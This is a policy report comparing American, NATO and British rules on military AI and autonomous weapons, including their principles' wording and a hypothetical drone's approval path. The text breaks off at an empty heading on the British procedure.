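# Pentagon autonomy policy and NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI

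## The NATO strategies and the American and British rules

The United States, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the United Kingdom have each written rules on how armed forces may use artificial intelligence (AI) and weapons that act without an operator. The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, was first, issuing its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and five ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO, an alliance of 32 countries, adopted an AI strategy in 2021, a plan for autonomous systems in 2022 and a revised strategy in 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in June 2022, and in February 2023 the US State Department launched a declaration for other governments to endorse. None of these texts is a treaty, though some give orders within one ministry and the others record governments'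 promises.

Allies have a practical reason to want their rules to match. In a joint operation, one country's drone may film a road, a second country's software may identify a vehicle in the footage as a rocket launcher, and a third country's artillery may fire on it. The gunners then rely on software they did not test and data they did not collect. If the vehicle turns out to be a school bus, all three governments have to explain what happened. A government that distrusts the software may also refuse to fire on the target. NATO's 2021 strategy gave interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to operate together, as the purpose of its AI principles. Principles can only partly achieve this, since two armies may both promise reliable software but test it to quite different standards.

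### AI, autonomy and autonomous weapons

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adopts American law's definition of AI for military use. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without an operator's control, and a system can have either AI or autonomy without the other.

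Much military AI is not used in weapons. The US Air Force introduced a chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes American agencies using such tools mainly to digest contracts, logistics data and intelligence reports. Conversely, a weapon may count as autonomous without using machine learning. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Homing on a radar signal takes no machine learning, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

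The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. The term includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose users intend it to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

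The Directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target, but this is not always clear. Just Security's analysis gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The Directive does not specify whether the operator has still selected each tank that the swarm then hunts down. The classification also depends on how the weapon is meant to be used. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. Used that way, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, although the same hardware could serve as an autonomous one.

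Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous functions, including those that don't use AI. The Pentagon's and NATO's AI principles cover AI in both weapons and other systems. An office chatbot falls under the principles alone. An American version of the Harpy would fall under the Directive, but probably not under the principles. A drone that finds tanks by machine vision falls under both.

### NATO's strategy of 2021 and the revision of 2024

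NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, according to the chronology in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). The public has only a summary. It sets out four aims:

- to give NATO and its members a foundation for leading by example in the responsible use of AI;
- to speed up the adoption of AI and improve interoperability;
- to protect the allies' AI and their ability to innovate;
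- to guard against malicious use of AI by states and others.

NATO's AI strategy combined responsible use with fast adoption from the start, through six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to every type of AI application throughout its life. The strategy's summary also provides for risk or impact assessments before NATO deploys AI, test centres that would develop best practices, and work with the bodies that set civilian AI standards.

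NATO decides by consensus, without votes, so every member government has to accept a text. The United States and Britain therefore both accepted the whole strategy, and nothing in it could go further than the most reluctant member would allow. NATO also has few forces of its own. Most soldiers, aircraft and ships belong to member states and remain under national law and rules even when they serve under a NATO commander. Accordingly, the 2021 summary states that the principles "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international obligations. NATO describes the principles as a baseline and acknowledges that some allies already had their own. A member that fell short of the baseline would break a political promise to its allies, but no NATO court could hear a complaint.

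Allied leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, again releasing only a summary. NATO listed the six principles in the same order, with no new wording. It made small edits to the four aims from 2021. In the second, it changed "proposals" for AI uses to "delivery" of them, and it added a phrase on managing risks to the third.

The first addition was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. ChatGPT did not exist when ministers approved the first strategy. The revision calls it vital for NATO to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible", which Breaking Defense took as a sign of relative optimism. The revision does not specify what NATO should use them for. The summary also names problems absent from its predecessor: a possible shortage of good public data for training models, the energy that large models consume,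 and the question of who is accountable when people and machines work as a team.

A list of nine desired outcomes is the second addition, though a qualified one. They are:

1. more AI use cases for NATO's own organisation, in line with the six principles;
2. measurable steps to build AI into allied forces;
3. a workforce that is ready for AI;
4. standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible adoption;
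5. a better understanding of AI trends, including how adversaries use the technology;
6. the main parts of an alliance-wide system for testing AI;
7. growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance;
8. a larger role in shaping international norms;
9. measures for the points where AI meets other new technologies.

The revision updated and extended the 2021 strategy's six outcomes. The 2021 summary did not list those six, so an outsider cannot tell which of the revision's nine outcomes are new.

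The second outcome affects national forces most directly, because it works through the NATO Defence Planning Process. In this recurring cycle, the alliance estimates what forces it needs, asks each member to supply a share, and reviews what each has delivered. Adding AI to the cycle gives governments targets that their allies will check. The steps measure the integration of AI into military capabilities, but the public text mentions no matching measure of whether those capabilities follow the six principles, leaving that assessment to the templates and review processes of the fourth outcome.

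NATO's language on testing became firmer between the 2021 and 2024 strategies. The 2021 strategy said national test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions. In the 2024 version, the alliance's testing system draws on the centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. The 2024 version also states that allied facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and consistent with the principles, but NATO has published no deadline for this.

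Both summaries cover disinformation. In the earlier one, NATO was concerned that adversaries might use it to turn the public against the military use of AI. By 2024 NATO was warning that AI-enabled information operations might affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise societies and armed forces in a conflict. These concerns belong to the defensive side of the strategy and have little to do with the rules for weapons.

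Two NATO bodies are mainly responsible for this work. The Digital Policy Committee, made up of member state representatives, is the lead committee for AI. The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose members come from government, universities, companies and civil society, has the task of putting the six principles into practice.

### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

The AI strategy contains little about weapons specifically. NATO addressed autonomy separately in the Autonomy Implementation Plan, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, when they also approved the Review Board. The plan's public summary includes two commitments that matter for weapons.

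First, NATO confirmed that the six principles apply to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". The 2021 strategy may have left unclear whether its principles for AI also covered armed drones. The new wording still excludes autonomous weapons that don't use AI, such as the Harpy.

The other commitment, on lethal autonomous weapons, covers part of that remainder. NATO undertook to align with eleven guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had endorsed in 2019. The convention is a UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The principles are not legally binding. They affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to all weapons, with or without AI, including any future lethal autonomous ones. The parties, including Russia and China, had adopted the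 principles by consensus, so the United States and Britain took on no commitment through NATO's alignment that they had not already accepted in Geneva.

The summary lists seven outcomes, the first of which is that allies should have "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems". Ministers therefore approved a plan for autonomy before the alliance had publicly settled what the word covers. The Pentagon had adopted a definition ten years earlier. Another outcome is for allies to combine their autonomous systems in operations and manage "different levels of autonomy", which will be hard if members define those levels differently.

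### The American and British documents

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the first version (Scharre, 2023). The Pentagon issued that version in November 2012, made administrative corrections in 2017, and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with a version approved by Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks. According to the Pentagon's own news report (Garamone, 2023), the core did not change, and the Pentagon updated the Directive because of new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. The Directive bans no class of weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026),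 a secondary senior-level review for some autonomous weapons. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or mines. NSPM-11 ordered an update in June 2026.

The civilian staff of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is responsible for the Directive. Under its 2023 text, requests for senior approval of a weapon go to the Under Secretary, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. That address was soon out of date. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, had become director of the new office in April 2022, and by July 2023 the Pentagon had merged it with a force-planning office under his leadership, as The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) reported. The Pentagon reorganised the policy staff again in October 2025, according to Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025). The staff list that the Department of War has published since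 then includes no office for emerging capabilities, and the nearest equivalent is Strategy and Force Development.

It is uncertain whether that office has inherited the work. Its published mission covers strategy, planning scenarios and long-term trends, and does not mention autonomous weapons. The omission proves little, because the merged office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, did not mention them either, even though Horowitz discussed the Pentagon's autonomy policy in public while he ran that office. The Directive makes specific senior officials responsible for reviewing weapons, so that duty does not lapse with the office, but it is harder for allies to know whom to contact.

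The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international counterpart. The State Department launched it in February 2023 at a conference on military AI in The Hague, three weeks after the new Directive. It issued a revised text that November, which a first group of other governments, including Britain, endorsed the same month. The declaration covers both military AI in general and autonomous functions, but is not legally binding. The Pentagon's policy staff took part in the diplomacy. Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* reports that in June 2023 Horowitz, then head of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, stressed the American commitment to leading the international discussion and pointed to the Pentagon's own policies as its foundation.

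Britain's Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, eight months after Britain had joined the consensus on NATO's strategy. It is mainly a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces. The ethical commitments are in a policy statement published alongside it, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", which the ministry prepared with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. The statement contains the ministry's own principles and its position on AI in weapons.

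Only the national policies give instructions to people who build or use weapons. An American programme manager has to follow Directive 3000.09, and a British one has to follow the Ministry of Defence's policy, but either government can rewrite its own policy without asking its legislature or an ally. The law of armed conflict underlies all the documents and binds American and British forces whatever their defence ministries decide about AI.

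| Date | Document | Issuer | Whom it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012; new text January 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon | All parts of the Pentagon, including the armed forces | Yes, as internal policy |
| February 2020 | Pentagon AI principles | US Secretary of Defense | The Pentagon's use of AI | Yes, as internal policy |
| October 2021 | NATO AI strategy | NATO defence ministers | NATO bodies and member states | Politically, not legally |
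| June 2022 | UK Defence AI Strategy and "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" | UK Ministry of Defence | The ministry and the British armed forces | Yes, as internal policy |
| October 2022 | Autonomy Implementation Plan | NATO defence ministers | NATO bodies and member states | Politically, not legally |
| February 2023; revised text November 2023 | Political Declaration | US State Department | Governments that endorse it | Politically, not legally |
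| July 2024 | Revised NATO AI strategy | Leaders of the NATO countries | NATO bodies and member states | Politically, not legally |

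## How closely the principles match in wording

The Pentagon, NATO and Britain each published a list of AI principles, and the Political Declaration amounts to a fourth. The Pentagon's five appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and Britain's five in an annex to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The final text of the declaration has ten measures, lettered A to J. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint them with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, who advises the Pentagon's policy staff on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not.

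The table groups the clauses by subject. "None" means that a list has no clause on the subject, though its issuer may address it elsewhere.

| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | UK, 2022 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | None | Lawfulness: follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | None, but the preamble treats existing law as the foundation | B: take steps such as legal reviews; consider using AI to protect civilians |
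| Human responsibility | Responsible: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability: the same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | Responsibility: establish who is responsible and how people exercise control | E: relevant staff take "appropriate care" |
| Understanding | Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology; methods, data sources and documents are "transparent and auditable" | Explainability and traceability: applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Understanding: relevant people understand systems and their outputs | F: methods, data sources and documents are transparent to defence staff, who can audit them. G: train users and approvers, and counter automation bias (over-trust in machines) |
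| Reliability | Reliable: "explicit, well-defined uses"; lifelong testing for safety, security and effectiveness | Reliability: "explicit, well-defined use cases"; lifelong testing for safety, security and robustness | Reliability: systems are "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | H: "explicit, well-defined uses". I: rigorous lifelong testing; monitoring of systems that keep learning |
| Misbehaving systems | Governable: ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate | Governability: ability to detect and avoid them, and to take steps "such as" deactivation | None | J: appropriate safeguards, "such as" detection and a response, for example deactivation |
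| Bias | Equitable: "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation: "proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets | Bias and harm mitigation: "proactively mitigate" the risk of unintended biases or harms | D: "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias |
| Effects on people | None | None | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on people throughout a system's life | None |
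| Senior oversight | None | None | None | C: senior officials oversee high-consequence systems |
| Adoption | None | None | None | A: armed forces adopt and implement the principles |

The reliability principles of the Pentagon, NATO and the declaration differ by only a few words. Britain makes most of the same points in its own words. Its human-centricity principle, which requires respect for everyone a system affects, including "targets of military action", has no counterpart in the other lists.

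### Bias and malfunction

The Pentagon promises "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, and NATO promises "proactive steps". The first version of the State Department's declaration used "deliberate", according to the measures reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The November version uses "proactive". In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) reads the change as stressing that armed forces should fix bias before it shows. That is a reasonable reading, since a team that waits for complaints before acting could still call its steps deliberate, but hardly proactive. However, a team that checks its training data before the first trial would satisfy either word. None of the lists sets a maximum acceptable level of bias.

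All four qualify bias as unintended. As an example of deliberate bias, Steene and Jenks describe promotion software that an army builds to favour air defence officers or people with language skills. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the Pentagon's principles, explains in its *AI Principles* that it also avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. The British clause is the broadest. It also covers harms such as privacy lapses and damage from unpredictable behaviour, and it applies again whenever a system learns or moves to a new setting.

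The clauses on malfunction differ more in substance. The Pentagon's principle requires the department to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO requires the ability to "take steps" and gives deactivation as an example. Paragraph J is looser still, because it lists both detection and deactivation only as examples of "appropriate safeguards".

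If an attack drone loses radio contact with its operator, the Pentagon's wording calls for some means of stopping it, perhaps an automatic abort. A government relying on paragraph J could argue that a short flight time and a small search area were sufficient safeguards. Steene and Jenks would make the safeguards stricter for graver failures. Their example is software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it faster than a person could react. Britain's principles contain no deactivation clause, but under them the official who takes on a system's risks must refuse unless satisfied that he or she can exercise enough control over it.

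### Law and senior oversight

Only NATO makes lawfulness a principle, but the law of armed conflict binds American and British forces anyway. The mention of human rights law matters more, because armed forces also use AI outside war, for instance to screen recruits or watch a border. NATO and Britain both mention it, with the qualifier "as applicable", but the Pentagon's principles and the declaration do not. The opening paragraph of the declaration's February version, the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), mentioned only humanitarian law. The November version widened this to all applicable international law. A state with human rights obligations therefore still has to meet them, but the declaration gives its allies no agreed list of those obligations.

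Paragraph C, on senior oversight, has no counterpart in the other three lists. It covers systems "with high-consequence applications", a term the declaration leaves undefined, and these need not be weapons. Software that only recommends targets could qualify, although Directive 3000.09 might not cover it. Steene and Jenks point out that the paragraph applies to the development and deployment of a system and leaves its use to other measures. The February version covered "all" such systems, but in November the drafters deleted "all" and added that oversight should be effective and appropriate.

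### The human role

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from Directive 3000.09, not from the AI principles. American diplomats defended it in 2016, in a statement that the Defense Innovation Board quotes, arguing that the right level depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how near civilians are and what means of control the operator has. The phrase permits a weapon to choose its own targets after launch if commanders could sensibly judge beforehand where and against what to use it. It forbids a design that prevents them from making that judgment, such as a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. It sets no minimum level of human contact during the attack.

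NATO's principle of "clear human responsibility" concerns who is accountable for the result. It permits any degree of autonomy, but only if a government can identify a person responsible for the system's mistakes. A commander could be clearly responsible for a strike that he or she had no means of preventing. NATO's accompanying references to "judgment and care" and "appropriate human-machine interaction" partly address this problem, but NATO does not specify how much of either is enough.

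Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence says this can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. It says live supervision is sometimes unsuitable. For example, a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. The ministry also says Britain does not intend to develop "fully autonomous weapon systems".

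The American and British governments define the terms differently, so this may not ban anything the Pentagon allows. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it picks targets after activation, even if an operator has confined it to one valley for one hour. Britain could treat those limits as human involvement and field the same weapon. The two policies would conflict only over a weapon with limits so loose that British officials saw no human control in them, while American officials still found the level of human judgment appropriate.

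British policy has since adopted a stronger-sounding term. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* is based on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through the same context-appropriate involvement. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The site's 2026 article compares the American, British and NATO formulas and calls them "siblings, not three crisp alternatives", because all three are based on the same law of targeting. According to the article, they differ in the procedures, training and record-keeping that each implies. It opens with a scenario in which an Australian commander has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's software, and asks the legal officer whether they are operating to the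 partner's standard or their own.

### What changed in the declaration during 2023

The February text had twelve measures. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) reported in October that it had no announced endorsers. Depp describes the text as essentially a restatement of existing American policy. The United States reopened the wording to win support.

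Two measures disappeared from the list. One had asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Depp attributes its removal to states without nuclear weapons, which feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would legitimise them. Britain had no evident objection. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that Britain had made the same commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper with the United States and France. Britain later endorsed similar language in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea.

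The other measure was a promise to continue discussions. The new version keeps this promise among the commitments at the end, although Depp writes that it was abandoned. The new version did drop the measure's request that states discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI.

The drafters also removed "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on care. That phrase most directly tied the declaration to Directive 3000.09, and neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain why it was deleted. The final text instead relies on trained users making "context-informed judgments" and on a responsible chain of command.

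Some changes strengthened the text. The drafters added the warning about automation bias and the suggestion that states use AI to protect civilians. They also required development methods to be transparent as well as auditable, which Depp considers a stronger commitment. This brought the declaration closer to the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which already included both words.

Allies had some part in the wording. Steene and Jenks credit "allies and partners" alongside American officials, and Depp attributes most of the edits to negotiation over individual words. Neither account links any edit to a particular government, so Britain's contribution remains unknown.

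### Borrowing and resemblance

Paragraph D is the clearest case of borrowing. Steene and Jenks say it is based on the Pentagon's "equitable" principle, and Steene was in a position to know. Their evidence on paragraph C is weaker. They cite Directive 3000.09's senior reviews, held before formal development and again before fielding, as an example of the oversight the paragraph calls for, but they don't say the paragraph came from those reviews. In a news report carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, said the declaration built on the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomous weapons.

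NATO says it based its principles on "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, but does not name any ally. NATO had few formal models to choose from. Two months before its strategy appeared, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) found that the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for military AI.

The lists could also be similar because they drew on the same civilian sources. The Defense Innovation Board's team surveyed existing AI ethics principles before writing its own, and Britain's defence ministry worked with a civilian data ethics centre. Stanley-Lockman notes that five European governments, including France and Germany, cited the European Union's civilian guidelines on trustworthy AI in a joint paper on defence. Shared sources would explain why every list mentions reliability and bias, but would not easily explain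 why whole phrases recur.

The Board's draft of 2019 offers a way to test this, because the Pentagon edited it before adopting the principles:

| Board's draft, 2019 | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate levels of judgment" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | "unintended consequences" |
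| "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | "unintended behaviour" |
| "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and robustness" |

NATO uses the Pentagon's edited wording in three of the four cases. The exception is "robustness", a common term in civilian AI policy. NATO's drafters therefore almost certainly worked from the Pentagon's adopted text or from a document that copied it, though NATO has not said so.

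Some of the declaration's wording seems in turn to have come from NATO. Besides "proactive steps", the November version gained the clause "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior", which matches NATO's principle on governability but not the Pentagon's. Steene and Jenks note the similarity between paragraph D and NATO's principle but don't name NATO as a source. One plausible explanation is that European governments preferred language they had already accepted.

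For Britain, the evidence suggests coordinated aims more than shared drafting. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the ethics centre that worked on the British principles, says the framework aims to harmonise with allies' approaches. The British principles share headings with NATO's but hardly any sentences. One statement in the preamble, that the principles "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations", closely matches NATO's earlier wording.

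People may have carried ideas between Britain and the United States even where the wording differs. The British ministry's ethics panel included Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who attended in a personal capacity. Another member, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, had written a 2016 paper on human control with Heather Roff, who later helped write the Defense Innovation Board's principles. The panel had no role in British policy on lethal autonomous weapons, so it probably wasn't the source of "context-appropriate human involvement".

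### Where the governments met

Allies were involved before the United States had a text for them to copy. In August 2018 the Pentagon formed a working group on AI ethics that included international partners, though the Board does not name the countries. The group met 13 times while the Board prepared its proposals. Stanley-Lockman reports that in the same year, inside NATO, General Denis Mercier warned senior leaders that legal, ethical and political differences over new technology could "endanger our capacity to operate together".

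The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a regular forum for officials, in September 2020, seven months after the Pentagon adopted its principles. Delegates from 13 countries discussed how to define and apply such principles, according to the JAIC. About 80 of the roughly 100 participants came from outside the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020). Only seven of NATO's 30 members at the time took part: Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Norway and the United States. Germany and the Netherlands had joined by May 2021, along with Singapore. In October 2021, the month NATO adopted its principles, Britain became the first country outside the United States to host the forum. The two-day agenda covered policies, standards and risk management, according to the UK Ministry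 of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021).

The timing is consistent with the Pentagon's wording having spread, but these accounts describe delegates sharing practices and don't mention them negotiating a common text. Any such negotiation more likely took place in NATO's own committees, where all the allies had to agree.

The states that endorsed the declaration first met in March 2024, at the University of Maryland, too late to influence its wording. An official told Breaking Defense that the State Department wanted them to meet every year and share methods, including the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries, some of them observers. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria,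 Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The group chaired by the United States and Bahrain took on assurance, which includes testing and safeguards, and the full meeting was due to reconvene in 2025, according to GovConExec.

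## How one weapon would be approved under each set of rules

In this imagined case, an American company builds a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. The crew sets a search area of five by five kilometres and a time limit of thirty minutes. Within those limits, the drone uses machine-vision software to look for armoured vehicles and attacks the first one it identifies, without a further order. If it finds none, it disarms itself and crashes. The crew can watch its video and call off an attack as long as the radio link holds. A US Army unit wants to take the munition to a British-led NATO battlegroup, a mixed force of about a thousand soldiers like the one Britain leads in Estonia.

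### The American reviews

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the Army must first classify the munition. It is autonomous because the crew chooses only a place and a kind of vehicle, not particular targets. It also counts as operator-supervised if the crew can step in before unacceptable damage occurs, but the Army could hardly rely on the crew to do so against an enemy that jams radios.

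The same hardware could count as semi-autonomous if the Army used it differently. Suppose scouts have seen four tanks in a wood, and the crew sets a search area so small that the munition will probably find only those four. The Directive treats homing munitions used this way as semi-autonomous. The Army could then skip the senior review, provided it did not intend the munition to work autonomously in any mode. It would have to document that decision before development and again before fielding.

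Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

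A munition that searches for tanks fits none of these exemptions. A unit might claim the exemption for defending bases if it kept the munition only to stop an armoured assault on its own camp, but its commanders would then need separate approval to use the munition in an attack.

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development, which begins once engineers have completed a preliminary design. They are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American military officer. A working group that includes lawyers and testing experts advises them. The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a preliminary legal review and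 plans for testing.

In a mixed battlegroup, some of the vehicles that are not targets are British. The Directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of American operations, so a strike on a British tank would count. However, it does not require reviewers to ask which allied vehicles the software can recognise.

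The Army then has to test the munition in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. For this weapon, that would mean decoy tanks, camouflage nets and jammed radios. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. The Directive sets no pass mark and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system and found that they explicitly cover AI testing only when combined with supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office.

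A second senior review takes place before fielding. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two reviewers stay the same. They now need completed tests, working training for crews, a system for monitoring changes, and a full legal review, whereas plans were enough at the first review. Their approval covers only what they have examined. If they approved the munition for deserts and the Army then wanted it for Baltic forests, it would need both senior reviews again, provided the two settings differed substantially.

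The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the Directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, and it sets no time limit. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration, under a law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must also send Congress annual reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Neither requirement obliges the Pentagon to inform allies.

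Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text made an ill-defined process usable without adding major new limits. It contains a flowchart, and project managers can ask the working group whether their weapon needs a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the text was meant to let them go ahead.

The Directive mentions allies only in connection with weapons sales or transfers and doctrine for combined operations. An American unit that keeps its own munitions is not transferring them, so the Army could complete every step without telling the British commander anything about the weapon.

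### What NATO can check

NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so the Army needs no permission from it either. NATO (2022) set up its Review Board as a forum and a source of practical tools, with one nominee from each member country. The board can share good practice and write standards and assessment methods, all for members to adopt if they wish. It has no power to inspect the munition, demand its test results or keep it out of a battlegroup. Under its founding document, it should also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the adoption of AI.

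The board's main project was a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO planned it as a process standard, which sets out how an organisation should develop a system rather than how well the system must perform. A certificate might therefore have shown the British commander that the munition's makers had documented their training data, but not how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

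Even that certificate may not exist. The board began work on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a NATO official's presentation from May 2024, still described standards, assessments and toolkits as the board's task and mentioned no finished standard. Six months later Britain's defence ministry wrote that the board was still developing the standard. NATO's chronology, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but no completion. The board may have finished a standard for internal use, but industry was among the intended users, and companies would need to see the standard to follow it.

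The assessment templates that NATO's 2024 strategy called for are no easier to trace. The strategy also lists "a baseline recommendation of best practices" in testing and certification as a future goal.

NATO has made more visible progress on test sites. In March 2024 DIANA, its accelerator for start-ups, expanded its network from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 countries. NATO gives no later total. These centres help companies develop their technology, but the total is a poor guide to how many could test an armed drone in realistic conditions.

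A separate network of Innovation Ranges comes closer to what the munition needs. In June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create it. The Latvian range, which specialises in uncrewed systems, began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in March 2026. NATO's account does not name the systems tested or mention the six principles. In theory, the US Army could test its munition there and let British officers watch, which would probably give them more confidence in it than a certificate would.

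NATO has stricter rules for what it buys itself. In March 2025 its communications agency bought Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. The software combines intelligence from many sources and supports planning and targeting. NATO said the purchase took only six months from the statement of need. Under NATO's 2022 rules, the people in charge of such a project must periodically assess for themselves whether it follows the six principles, and must comply with the certification standard "once issued".

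Without a standard in force, self-assessment is the main check those rules provide, and they do not require NATO to publish the results. The November 2026 overview of its innovation work does not mention Maven. NATO may well have assessed Maven carefully, but these public documents do not show whether it did. An assessment would matter for the battlegroup too, because staff could use Maven to decide where the munition should search. NATO's principles would then apply to the software used to choose the area, and American rules would apply to the weapon sent there.

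### The British procedure

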